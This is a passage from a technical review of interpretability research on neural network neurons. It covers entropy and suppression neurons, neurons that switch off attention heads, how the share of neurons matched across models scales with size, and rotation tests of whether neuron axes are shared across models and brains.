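Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to be active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that such a neuron responds when a year is plausible but not certain. They also found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens, and propose that these neurons form an ensemble, as they suggested for near-duplicates, to estimate whether a token from that set, such as a year, comes next.

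Lad and colleagues tested part of this idea in GPT-2 XL. They collected equal numbers of texts in which the next token was and was not "ing", and recorded the activations of the 32 most active prediction and suppression neurons. They then trained simple classifiers on these activations to predict whether the next token was "ing". Every classifier that used several neurons was more accurate than any that used one, and some were more accurate than the model's own predictions. But a classifier with more inputs would normally do better even if the neurons responded to different cues. The ensemble explanation requires several neurons to estimate the same thing with separate errors, and this experiment did not measure their errors.

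In a second experiment, the researchers deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. This is consistent with the models acting as ensembles, since no single layer was indispensable except the first, which was an exception in all models. But one would expect the same result from any network in which each layer adds a small correction to a running sum.

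The role of the suppression neurons in the last layers is also less certain than their number. Lad and colleagues call this stage "residual sharpening" because the neurons may remove unlikely tokens, concentrating the prediction on the remaining ones. In some Pythia models, however, predictions became less concentrated in the last layers, possibly because suppression neurons were correcting overconfidence. Gerstner and Schütze also found late neurons that write back the same meaning they detect, which would reinforce an existing prediction. They planned to test what each type contributes by removing it, and Nandan and colleagues likewise leave the removal of whole neuron families to future work.

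### Entropy neurons

Most of the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium respond to the marker that opens each text, but Gurnee and colleagues found an exception in the neuron with the 15th largest weights, L23.945 (number 945 in layer 23, the last). It had the lowest variance in token scores of any neuron in the model. It seemed to do almost nothing, since a neuron in the last layer cannot act through later layers.

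The final layer normalization offers another route. It subtracts the average of the residual stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation, the scale:

LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean(x)) / scale(x)

Adding a large vector to the stream increases the scale. If the unembedding hardly responds to that vector's direction, the vector's only notable effect is to shrink everything else. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 17.3 to a stream of length 10 (after subtracting the average) gives a new length of √(10² + 17.3²) ≈ 20. The scale doubles, so all logits that come from the original stream halve.

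The model turns logits s into probabilities with the softmax function, and entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) and entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The table shows what halving does to a choice between three tokens. The loss is −log p for the token that actually comes next.

| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | Loss if the first token is correct | Loss if the third token is correct |
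|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% | 1.02 | 0.68 | 1.68 |

The model ranks the possible outputs in the same order but spreads probability more evenly among them. Its loss is slightly higher if its first choice is right, and lower by a larger amount if its last choice is right.

To check that L23.945 works this way, Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at increasingly large values and did the same for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Increasing L23.945's activation sharply raised the scale and the entropy, while the rank of the correct token mostly stayed the same. The loss went up or down depending on whether the model had been underconfident or overconfident. They call L23.945 an entropy neuron.

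They also found a neuron with the opposite effect, L22.2882. Its output weights have a cosine similarity of −0.886 with those of L23.945, so the two neurons write in nearly opposite directions. Activating L22.2882 reduced the scale and the entropy. It can do this only if the residual stream already has a component along the entropy neuron's direction for it to cancel. In the numerical example, removing the added vector of length 17.3 would restore the logits 2, 1 and 0. The researchers suggest that the model keeps one or more such directions for adjusting its overall confidence.

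As they acknowledge, setting a neuron to artificially large values shows what it can do, but not necessarily how the model uses it on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the activation of L23.945 even lowered the entropy.

### Directions that the unembedding almost ignores

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons at their natural activations and explained why the neurons' large weights have little direct effect on the logits. They decomposed the unembedding of GPT-2 small into 768 directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies it. These values drop to nearly zero from about the 755th direction on. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those last directions, which the researchers call an effective null space.

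They then measured how much of a neuron's effect passes through the scale. For each neuron, they replaced its activation with its average over 25,600 tokens and recorded the change in loss (the total effect). They repeated this with the scale frozen at its original value to isolate the direct effect on the logits. If the total effect were 0.10 and the direct effect 0.02, 80% of the effect would pass through the scale. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was clearly smaller than the total effect, and sometimes only a small fraction of it.

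Neurons of this type also appeared in GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. About 80% of their effect passed through the scale in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Training choices may explain some of this difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout, and the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space.

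Baroni and colleagues provide an independent test. They gradually replaced every layer normalization in GPT-2 with a version that divides by a constant, retraining the model briefly after each replacement. Removing any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss of the original GPT-2 medium but did not change the loss of the modified model. Stolfo and colleagues' account predicts this, because the scale could no longer change. Ordinary retraining also weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The modified model was more confident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues doubt that losing the entropy neurons alone explains such a large change.

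The term "null space" may be too strong. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) argues that the weakest directions have more influence than their singular values suggest. Its analysis holds the scale fixed, so this influence is separate from the effect that entropy neurons have through the scale. If it extends to the directions that entropy neurons write in, these neurons also adjust particular logits.

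### When entropy neurons are active

Stolfo and colleagues found that one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, it was active at the token "Mes", after which the model wrongly predicted "otherapy".

Repeated text is a good test because models become very confident when they can copy. The researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens and, during the repetition, capped the neuron's activation at its first-pass average. This lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, and by up to 20% on naturally occurring repetitions. The neuron's activation depended on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Switching off three of them brought the activation close to its first-pass level.

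Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons also restrain copying when the text is false. Their prompts had the form "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", which a model can complete with "Italy" by copying or with "France" from its own knowledge. In Phi-1.5, they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their averages. The model switched to copying on 0.4% of the prompts it had answered from its own knowledge, compared with 0.2% when they did the same to random neurons. On prompts where its answer had been neither copied nor from its own knowledge, it switched on 2.5%, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The neurons restrain copying, but most answers stayed the same.

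Tighidet and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, these neurons have smaller weights than other neurons, although the original definition included large weights. The researchers therefore selected neurons only by their low variance in token scores and by how much of their output falls in the null space.

Evidence that this role recurs comes from at least six model families, but each study examined only one training run per model. Gurnee and colleagues found an even more striking opposite pair in one of the Stanford GPT-2 small models, and Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in OpenAI's original GPT-2 small, a separate training run with the same design. None of these studies counted entropy neurons across a set of seeds or matched them by activation, so it is unknown how reliably a new seed produces them.

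The same applies to token frequency neurons, a second type that Stolfo and colleagues found in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 small. These neurons shift the model's prediction towards or away from the overall frequency of each token. Shifting towards it is a sensible fallback when the context gives little guidance. One neuron in Pythia-410M unexpectedly does this by suppressing common tokens, which works because the model overestimates them on average.

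### Neurons that switch off attention heads

The last role concerns attention heads. For each token, a head assigns the current and earlier tokens weights that sum to 1, then writes the weighted sum of their value vectors to the residual stream. Heads often put most of their weight on the marker at the beginning of the text, whose value vector is the same for every text and so carries no information about the text. In the GPT-2 medium model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the median head's output for this marker was 19.4 times smaller than its average output for other tokens.

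Attending more to the marker therefore makes a head's output smaller. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on "river", 0.2 on "bank" and 0.2 on the marker. If the marker's weight rises to 0.9, the other two fall to 0.075 and 0.025. Their ratio is still 3 to 1, but the head's output is about eight times smaller. Stolfo and colleagues switched off the induction heads in their experiment this way, by forcing them to attend only to the first token.

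A neuron in an earlier layer can have the same effect. Each head compares a query, which it computes from the current token's residual stream, with a key for every available token, and a better match gives a larger weight. Gurnee and colleagues scored each pair of neuron and head by

h = w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k

where W_Q is the matrix that computes the head's queries, k is its key for the marker, and w_out is rescaled to length 1. If h is positive, activating the neuron makes the head attend more to the marker. If h is negative, the neuron makes the head attend less to it.

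They confirmed the effect by experiment for neuron L4.3594, which had the highest score in layer 4 for head 0 of layer 5. They deleted the neuron's contribution from this head's input at the current token and left the rest of the network unchanged. When the neuron had been active, this reduced the head's attention to the marker and increased the size of the head's output, so the neuron had been suppressing that output.

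They give five more pairs of neurons and heads, and in some of these the neuron makes the head more active instead of less. Three of the five involve the same head, in layer 15. All six pairs come from a single GPT-2 medium model, so this role is the least tested. Models trained from any seed may well have some neurons that control attention this way, since attending to the marker is common across transformers. But these examples cannot show whether a model trained from another seed would have a neuron that controls the corresponding head, or whether that neuron would be active on the same text.

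## How the share of recurring neurons changes with model size

Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the share of universal neurons falls as models grow, partly because an earlier study had found fewer neurons with a good verbal explanation in larger language models. Their three small models were too few to check this. Dravid and colleagues studied the question in 2026 with models of up to 30 billion parameters. They counted Rosetta neurons, a concept from a 2023 paper on image models. A Rosetta neuron has a mutual nearest neighbour in an independently trained model.

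### Rosetta neurons in image models

*Rosetta Neurons* looked for channels that respond to the same things in eight image networks with different designs and tasks. Five of the networks analyse pictures. One of these learned from category labels, one from captions, and three without either. The other three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into pictures.

The researchers generated 1,600 pictures with a GAN, ran the other networks on the same pictures, and correlated every GAN channel with every channel of each other network. They kept only the GAN channels that had a match in every other network, so they compared image classifiers with each other only through the GAN.

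After the researchers grouped similar channels, about 50 concepts typically remained per dataset. In pictures of people holding a fish, these included the person's head and hand, the fish, and properties that are harder to name, such as contours and shading. The number of concepts can't be converted into a share of neurons because it counts groups of channels and depends on a narrow set of pictures.

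The researchers also used the matches to control the GAN. They lowered the activation of a chosen channel and searched for a GAN input that produced the altered activations. This emptied a glass of beer and removed food from a plate in the generated images. When they searched for inputs that reproduce real photographs, rewarding agreement between matched channels raised pixel accuracy from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. The matched channels therefore carry information that transfers from one network to another.

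However, the feature the channels share may differ from the obvious label. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, the "tongue" channels of two networks were both active where the tongue would normally be. Both networks had probably learned the surroundings of a tongue as well as the tongue.

### The power law

The 2023 method failed on diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many steps. For the 2026 study, Dravid and colleagues used newer diffusion models that need only one step. They matched these with models that analyse images, in 21 combinations of two or three models with up to about 5 billion parameters each. For text, they used another 21 combinations from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. Each combination contains models of similar size from different families.

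The number of Rosetta neurons R grew as a power of the number of neurons N:

R = c · Nᵃ

The exponent a was between about 0.5 and 0.7, so larger models have more neurons with a match, but these make up a smaller share of the total. An exponent of 1 would mean that the share stays constant. The table shows the effect of growing from 40,000 neurons, roughly the size of GPT-2 small, to 2 million, slightly more than in the largest models in the study.

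| Exponent | Growth in the number of matches | New share, relative to the old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 times | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10.5 times | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 31% |

For example, if 2,000 of the 40,000 neurons (5%) had a match and the exponent were 0.6, about 21,000 of the 2 million (1%) would have one.

The controls with untrained networks and misaligned inputs produced few matches, and their number did not grow systematically with size. Dravid and colleagues also loosened the matching rule for one series of language models and one of image models, accepting two neurons as a match if each was among the other's several nearest neighbours. The looser rule produced more matches, but the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1. Matches came from many depths in the network, so the growth doesn't depend on one group of layers, such as the early layers, which contain many token detectors.

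In one family of image models, DINOv3, the number of matches followed no clear trend with size, although it rose with size in the previous version, DINOv2. DINOv3 is trained with an extra constraint that keeps some internal statistics close to their values from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are distributed over neurons. If so, the power law depends on the training method as well as on size.

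### A model of limited capacity

To explain the exponent, Dravid and colleagues propose a model of how a network distributes features over its neurons. It assumes superposition, with more features than neurons, and has the following steps:

1. Rank the features by importance, meaning how much the network gains from being able to read each one clearly. The feature at rank r has importance C · r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. With β = 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.
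2. Give each feature an isolation score s. This is the variance the feature contributes to a neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron, for the neuron where this ratio is highest. At s = 1, the feature accounts for half of the neuron's variance.
3. Set the value of isolating a feature to its importance times log(1 + s). The logarithm reflects diminishing returns, since a clearer signal helps a lot when the signal is noisy and very little when it is already clear.
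4. Limit the sum of all isolation scores to κN, where κ is a constant. The reason is that normalization limits the total variance of the activations to an amount proportional to the number of neurons.
5. Find the scores with the highest total value. At the optimum, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every isolated feature, so r^(−β)/(1 + s) is constant. This gives 1 + s = (r₀/r)^β up to a cutoff rank r₀, and s = 0 beyond it.
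6. Set the sum of these scores equal to κN. For large networks, this makes r₀ proportional to N^(1/β).

A feature counts as a Rosetta neuron if its score exceeds a fixed threshold in both networks. The number of such features is a constant fraction of r₀, so it also grows as N^(1/β). Observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 therefore correspond to β between 2 and about 1.4.

If both networks isolate a feature equally well, the correlation between its neurons in the two networks equals the share of each neuron's variance that the feature accounts for, which is s/(1 + s), or 1 − (r/r₀)^β. In the table's example, β = 2 and the cutoff is at rank 100 in a network with 10,000 neurons, which puts it at rank 1,000 in a network with a million neurons.

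| Feature's rank | Score, 10,000 neurons | Correlation | Score, 1 million neurons | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 0.99 | 9,999 | 0.9999 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.75 | 399 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of s = 1, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, the smaller network has about 70 Rosetta neurons and the larger one about 707. The larger network has about ten times as many Rosetta neurons, although it has a hundred times as many neurons in total.

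### How well the model is supported

The observed exponents cannot confirm this account, because every exponent below 1 corresponds to some β above 1. An independent estimate of β, based on how quickly the importance of features falls in real text, would test it. In simulations by Dravid and colleagues, the standard matching procedure recovered the exponent 1/β. But they had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated networks, so the result shows that the matching procedure works and leaves open whether training distributes features this way.

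The formula for the number of matches doesn't require superposition, only enough features to reach the cutoff. Superposition, the assumption that features outnumber neurons, supports the theory's further claim that unmatched neurons each mix many of the features that have no neuron of their own.

The model is also implausible for the most important features. In the optimal allocation, the top feature gets between about a third (for β = 1.4) and 60% (for β = 2) of the budget, however large the network is. A single neuron would then have at least that share of the total variance the model allows for all neurons. The model is more useful for explaining the trend than for describing the most important features.

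The seed comparisons allow a rough check of the model's predicted correlations. According to the formula, the number of neurons with a correlation above c is proportional to (1 − c)^(1/β). With that exponent at 0.6, raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 should remove only 22% of the matches. In the GPT-2 small models that Nandan and colleagues compared, the same change removed 79%. Excess correlation subtracts a baseline, so the effective cut-off is stricter, but even a baseline of 0.3 for every neuron would raise the predicted drop only to about 48%. Real networks seem to have fewer near-perfect matches, relative to moderate ones, than the model predicts.

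### Do matched neurons become more selective?

The model also predicts that a single feature will increasingly dominate each matched neuron as N grows, because the budget grows in proportion to N but the number of matched neurons grows only as N^(1/β). At an exponent of 0.6, the average isolation score would grow about fivefold between 40,000 and 2 million neurons, while the average score of the remaining features would shrink towards zero. Dravid and colleagues call this divergence the neuron polarization effect.

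The researchers measured selectivity in language models by comparing each neuron's output weights with the unembedding vector of every token, then computing the excess kurtosis of these similarities (kurtosis minus 3, which is near 0 for a bell-shaped distribution). In Pythia, average excess kurtosis rose with model size for matched neurons but fell and stayed near 0 for unmatched neurons. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. The result doesn't follow from how the researchers chose the matched neurons, because matching uses only activations and this measure uses only weights.

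Part of the rise may come from the measure itself. Cosine similarities between unrelated directions shrink as the residual stream gets wider, so a few strong similarities stand out more. Suppose a neuron's output weights have a similarity of 0.3 with five tokens out of 50,000 and only random similarities with the others. Its excess kurtosis would be about 0.4 with the 768 coordinates of Pythia-160M and about 19 with the 5,120 of Pythia-12B, even though its similarity with the five tokens is the same. Real token vectors are not random, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. This effect cannot explain why the average fell for unmatched neurons, so that half of the result is more convincing.

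For image models, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that most activated a neuron, with maps of where the neuron was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the share of neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones.

They checked the judge by asking it to predict which of ten new pictures would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing it more pictures per neuron lowered the share of neurons judged monosemantic, but the gap between matched and unmatched neurons remained. The verdicts depend on how broadly one defines a feature. For example, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if "mammal" counts as one feature, but not if each species is a separate feature.

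The JavaScript neuron, with an F1 score of 0.98 against 0.09 for its unmatched counterpart, is an extreme example of this selectivity. Dravid and colleagues chose both neurons from layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B before running them on the code collection, so the results could not have influenced the choice. From each group, they took the neuron that responded most strongly to passages a language model had labelled as JavaScript. The benefit for training was smaller than one would expect from the F1 scores. Training on randomly selected code lowered GPT-2's perplexity on JavaScript from 6.73 to 3.59, about 85% of the improvement from training on code the matched neuron selected.

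### Other possible causes of the falling share

The study does not compare two seeds of the same model. Models from different families differ in training data, tokenization and often design, and these differences may matter more at larger sizes, because larger models learn rarer features and two text collections may differ most in their rare content. The matched share could then fall with size between families even if it stayed constant between seeds. Matching a pair of 30-billion-parameter models takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors, but training such a model twice takes far more compute. The language results at the largest size also come from a single pair, OPT-30B and Qwen2.5-32B.

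Dead neurons could add to the decline, since they are more common in larger OPT models and OPT models appear in 18 of the 21 language combinations. But they occur only in the first half of the network. Even if 70% of that half were dead, or 35% of all neurons, the matched share would fall by about a third. At an exponent of 0.6, it falls by about four fifths between 40,000 and 2 million neurons. The image models also follow a power law, and none of them are OPT models.

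A third concern is that the matching rule has no minimum correlation, so the total may include many weak matches, and their proportion may change with model size. Dravid and colleagues loosened the rule, which doesn't test for this. Their capacity model predicts the same exponent whatever the minimum correlation. Repeating the count with a minimum of 0.5, for example, would test whether strong matches follow the same law.

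### Comparison with the GPT-2 counts

The seed comparisons fit the power law poorly. GPT-2 medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small. With exponents of 0.5 to 0.7, the number of universal neurons should grow 1.6 to 2 times, and their share should fall from 4.16% to between 2.5% and 3.1%. Gurnee and colleagues instead found fewer universal neurons in the larger model, where they made up only 1.23% of all neurons.

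Pythia-160M is as large as GPT-2 small but has a share of only 1.26%. Starting from that share, the same power law predicts 0.8 to 0.9% for a model the size of GPT-2 medium. This is lower than the observed share, whereas the prediction from GPT-2 small was too high. Among these three models, the share differs more between the two families at the same size than the power law predicts it would change between the two sizes. Universal neurons and Rosetta neurons meet different criteria, so their shares need not follow the same law.

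## Testing whether shared neurons survive a rotation of the axes

The number of universal or Rosetta neurons depends on a cut-off or a matching rule. Researchers can avoid both by scoring how well two whole layers agree neuron by neuron, then rotating the axes of one layer step by step and recomputing the score. If the score falls, the two networks share something specific to the original axes.

### What a rotation changes

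A layer's activations on one input form a point with one coordinate per neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (3, 0) on one picture and (0, 4) on another. These points are 5 apart. A rotation by 45 degrees moves them to (2.12, 2.12) and (−2.83, 2.83), which are still 5 apart. A rotation preserves all distances, so CKA and other measures that don't depend on the choice of axes give the same result before and after. It changes only the individual neurons, because each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones.

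Suppose networks A and B have the same two neurons, whose activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The table shows how the correlation between matched neurons falls as we rotate A's axes.

| Rotation of A | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the matched neuron in B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The fall is larger in wider layers. In a layer of 512 unrelated neurons, a random rotation mixes all of them, and each mixture's highest correlation with any single neuron is only about 0.13. Neurons in real layers correlate with each other, which makes the fall much smaller.

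This test separates two hypotheses that Khosla and Williams (2023) name in *Soft Matching Distance*. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, networks trained from different starting weights develop similar individual neurons, so the score should fall steadily as the rotation increases. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, the networks may learn the same subspace, but their axes within it are unrelated. A's original axes then have no advantage over any others, so the score should stay about the same.

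To rotate gradually, they draw a random rotation Q and compute its fractional power

Q^α = exp(α log Q)

for values of α between 0 and 1. A rotation in many dimensions consists of turns in separate planes, each by its own angle, and Q^α multiplies all these angles by α. If Q turns one plane by 80 degrees, for example, Q^0.25 turns it by 20. At α = 0 the axes are the original ones, and at α = 1 they are random. The rotated baseline for universal neurons corresponds roughly to the endpoint α = 1.

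### Matching layers of different widths

One-to-one matching requires two layers with the same number of neurons. Khosla and Williams removed this restriction with the soft-matching distance. If xᵢ is the list of activations of neuron i in a layer X with Nₓ neurons, and yⱼ that of neuron j in a layer Y with N_y neurons, the distance is

d(X, Y) = √( min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² )

No entry of P may be negative, each of its rows must sum to 1/Nₓ, and each of its columns must sum to 1/N_y.

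This is the same kind of transport problem that Singh and Jaggi used to merge networks. Each neuron in X starts with mass 1/Nₓ, each neuron in Y ends with mass 1/N_y, and Pᵢⱼ is the mass moved from neuron i in X to neuron j in Y. The transport cost per unit of mass is the squared distance between the two neurons' activations.

If we subtract each neuron's average from its activations and scale them to length 1, the squared distance between two neurons equals 2 − 2r, where r is their correlation. The plan with the smallest average squared distance therefore also has the highest average correlation, Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ, which is called the soft-matching score. The table shows an invented example in which layer X has two neurons and layer Y has three. Each cell gives the correlation, followed by the amount sent in the best plan.

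| | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (sends 1/2) | 0.9; sends 1/3 | 0.8; sends 1/6 | 0.1; sends 0 |
| X2 (sends 1/2) | 0.2; sends 0 | 0.3; sends 1/6 | 0.7; sends 1/3 |

The score is 0.9/3 + 0.8/6 + 0.3/6 + 0.7/3, or about 0.72. Half of Y2's supply comes from X2, although their correlation is only 0.3, because the rest of X1's supply goes to Y1. If the layers have the same width, splitting a neuron's supply never raises the score, and the score is the average correlation after one-to-one matching.

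Semi-matching also works for layers of different widths, but it tends to overstate how similar wide layers are to others. Khosla and Williams give the example of two three-neuron networks with nothing in common and a third network that contains all six neurons. Semi-matching scores each small network as perfectly similar to the large one, and the two small networks as completely dissimilar to each other. Soft matching gives each small network a score of 0.5 with the large one, but it still assigns a partner to every neuron, including those with no real counterpart. ML Anthology lists a 2026 follow-up by Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, *Partial Soft-Matching Distance*, for layers in which only some neurons correspond.

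### Results for image classifiers and brains

Khosla and Williams first compared ResNet20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. In both an early and a late convolutional layer, the score was highest on the original axes and fell gradually as they rotated one network. The same happened when they compared a ResNet20 with a VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 categories.

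These curves are good evidence against the arbitrary basis hypothesis for image classifiers. They don't show how many neurons the networks share, because an average can fall by the same amount whether a few neurons lose a close match or all neurons lose a little. Khosla and Williams claim only that the axes agree more than they would by chance. The neurons' sparsity may also explain some of the fall, as it may with the rotated baseline.

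Khosla, Srivastava, Williams, McDermott and Kanwisher later applied the test to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (preprint 2024; *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). As de Varda and colleagues summarize it, the original axes of vision networks, hearing networks and sensory areas of the brain agree across systems more closely than rotated versions do. In a brain, the units may be single neurons or voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures. A voxel contains many thousands of neurons, so agreement between voxels does not show that single cells agree.

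### Comparing one-to-one, rotation and linear scores

The rotation test shows whether the axes matter, but not how much of the similarity between two networks depends on them. Kapoor and colleagues measured this by aligning the same pairs of layers in three ways:

- **Linear regression** predicts each neuron from any weighted sum of the other network's neurons.
- **Procrustes alignment** allows only a rotation or reflection of the other network's axes.
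- **Permutation** allows only a reordering of the neurons.

They scored each alignment by its correlation on held-out images. If two networks had the same neurons in a different order, all three scores would be 1. For the sum-and-difference neurons in the earlier example, the linear and Procrustes scores are 1, but the permutation score is only 0.71. If the networks represented different things, all three scores would be low.

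For pairs of ResNets and VGGs that differed only in their seed, the linear and Procrustes scores fell with depth, as the one-to-one scores did. The linear scores were only slightly higher than the Procrustes scores, while the permutation scores were clearly lower. Two seeds therefore arrange images in nearly the same geometry, up to a rotation, but their individual neurons agree less well. Randomly rotating the axes lowered the permutation scores in the VGGs too. In a VGG19, layer scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.80 on the original axes and from 0.17 to 0.56 on rotated ones, and the original axes scored at least 42% higher in every layer. (In the ResNet-18 the advantage ranged from 10% to 202%. The paper calls these figures drops, but a positive score cannot drop by 202%, so they must be relative to the rotated score.)

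The average Procrustes score was 145% higher in trained networks than in untrained ones in the first half of the layers, and 494% higher in the second half. Nearly all of the final agreement was present after the first pass through the training images, long before accuracy stopped improving. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the agreement comes mostly from the shared images and architecture rather than the finished solution to the task.

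They also tested the networks on 17 sets of unusual images, such as altered versions of ordinary photographs. Early layers remained closely aligned, but deeper layers diverged more as the images became less like the training data. Deep neurons that match on ordinary photographs may therefore respond differently to unusual ones.

To save computation, the researchers used only each channel's activation at the centre of each image, whereas Li and colleagues used every position in their 2015 study. A channel's agreement at the centre may not represent its agreement across the image.

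### The residual streams of language models

De Varda and colleagues ran the rotation test on 12 language models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mamba, which is not a transformer. Their "units" are coordinates of the residual stream after each block, not the MLP neurons that Gurnee and colleagues matched.

They ran 627 sentences through the models and averaged each unit's activations over the tokens in a sentence. They left out the first token and any final punctuation because their activations were orders of magnitude larger than those of other tokens and inflated the results. They then matched each unit in one model to the most correlated unit in the other, using 60% of the sentences, and measured the correlation of these pairs on a separate 20% so that chance matches would not raise the score. A strong negative correlation also counted as a match.

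They compared Pythia-160M with each of the other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. The average score was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The gap was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). It was positive for all 12 pairs and nearly the same at all four depths tested.

The two Pythia-160M seeds had the highest score on the original axes, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the other pairs' scores. Using the same design and data therefore made the models more similar overall without noticeably increasing the agreement between their axes. The cause of that agreement seems to be common to language models in general.

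Rotation also lowered the scores when the researchers matched model units to human brain scans and to linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical and how pleasant a word's meaning is. For the linguistic properties, the original axes scored 0.018 to 0.054 higher than rotated ones on average across models. For the most reliable voxels in the brain's language areas, rotation lowered the average score by 17% in one experiment and 27% in the other, although the scores were low, at 0.065 and 0.071.

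### How good the original axes could be

Random axes are a weak baseline, so De Varda and colleagues also used gradient descent to search for the rotation that scores highest on a given target. The table shows their results for all voxels in the language areas, averaged over models.

| Brain experiment | Random axes | Original axes | Best rotation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
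| 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, the original axes were about a third of the way from random axes to the best rotation. For other models and linguistic properties, they were much further from the best rotation. The researchers call the axes partially canonical, meaning that they line up with what other systems represent better than random axes do, but not as well as the best rotation does.

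The large gap for linguistic properties is less surprising given how few axes the test required. The researchers tested 16 sets of properties, which together need only 23 axes, and each model has hundreds. If a property corresponds to some direction in the residual stream, a rotation can align an axis with it, and hundreds of axes are more than enough for 23 directions. One rotation fitted to all 16 sets did almost exactly as well as a separate rotation for each. The result shows that the models represent these properties mostly along directions other than their own axes.

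According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes are much closer to the best rotation in vision networks and sensory areas of the brain. They suggest that language may require the same units to take part in many tasks at once, but leave open whether the difference comes from language itself or from current language models.

### When the axes start to agree

De Varda and colleagues also compared pairs of seeds of five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, at 29 points during training. Before training, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. By the end of training, it had grown to between 0.009 and 0.017, depending on the model. Most of the growth happened after about step 30,000 of 143,000, and the gap was still growing at the last checkpoint.

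This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that image classifiers agree almost fully after one pass through the data, because Kapoor and colleagues tracked the scores themselves, while de Varda and colleagues tracked the difference between two scores. In the four larger Pythia models, the scores also rose quickly at first, peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered. Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar pattern in these models' answers, which agreed most around step 1,000. Agreement along particular axes grew slowly throughout, even while overall agreement was falling.

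### Nine Pythia models and a random rotation

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) makes the stronger claim that the residual streams of nine seeds of Pythia-70m hold the same information but differ by a random rotation. This is the arbitrary basis hypothesis for the residual stream.

A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed's activations reconstructed those of the other seeds with an average explained variance between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the layer. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. When the activations were first rotated to match between seeds, using a rotation fitted by Procrustes alignment, the same autoencoder's explained variance was 0.85 to 0.99.

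The improvement shows that the seeds' activations have similar geometry, but it doesn't show that the rotation is random. Procrustes alignment can also find reorderings, so two networks with identical units in a different order would improve in the same way. McCann's forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* proposes that his account would be refuted by finding two much larger models for which the fitted rotation does not improve reconstruction. That test could not distinguish a random rotation from a reordering either.

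To show that R is random, McCann measured how far it is from the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place. For a matrix with d = 512 rows,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 · (the sum of R's diagonal entries)

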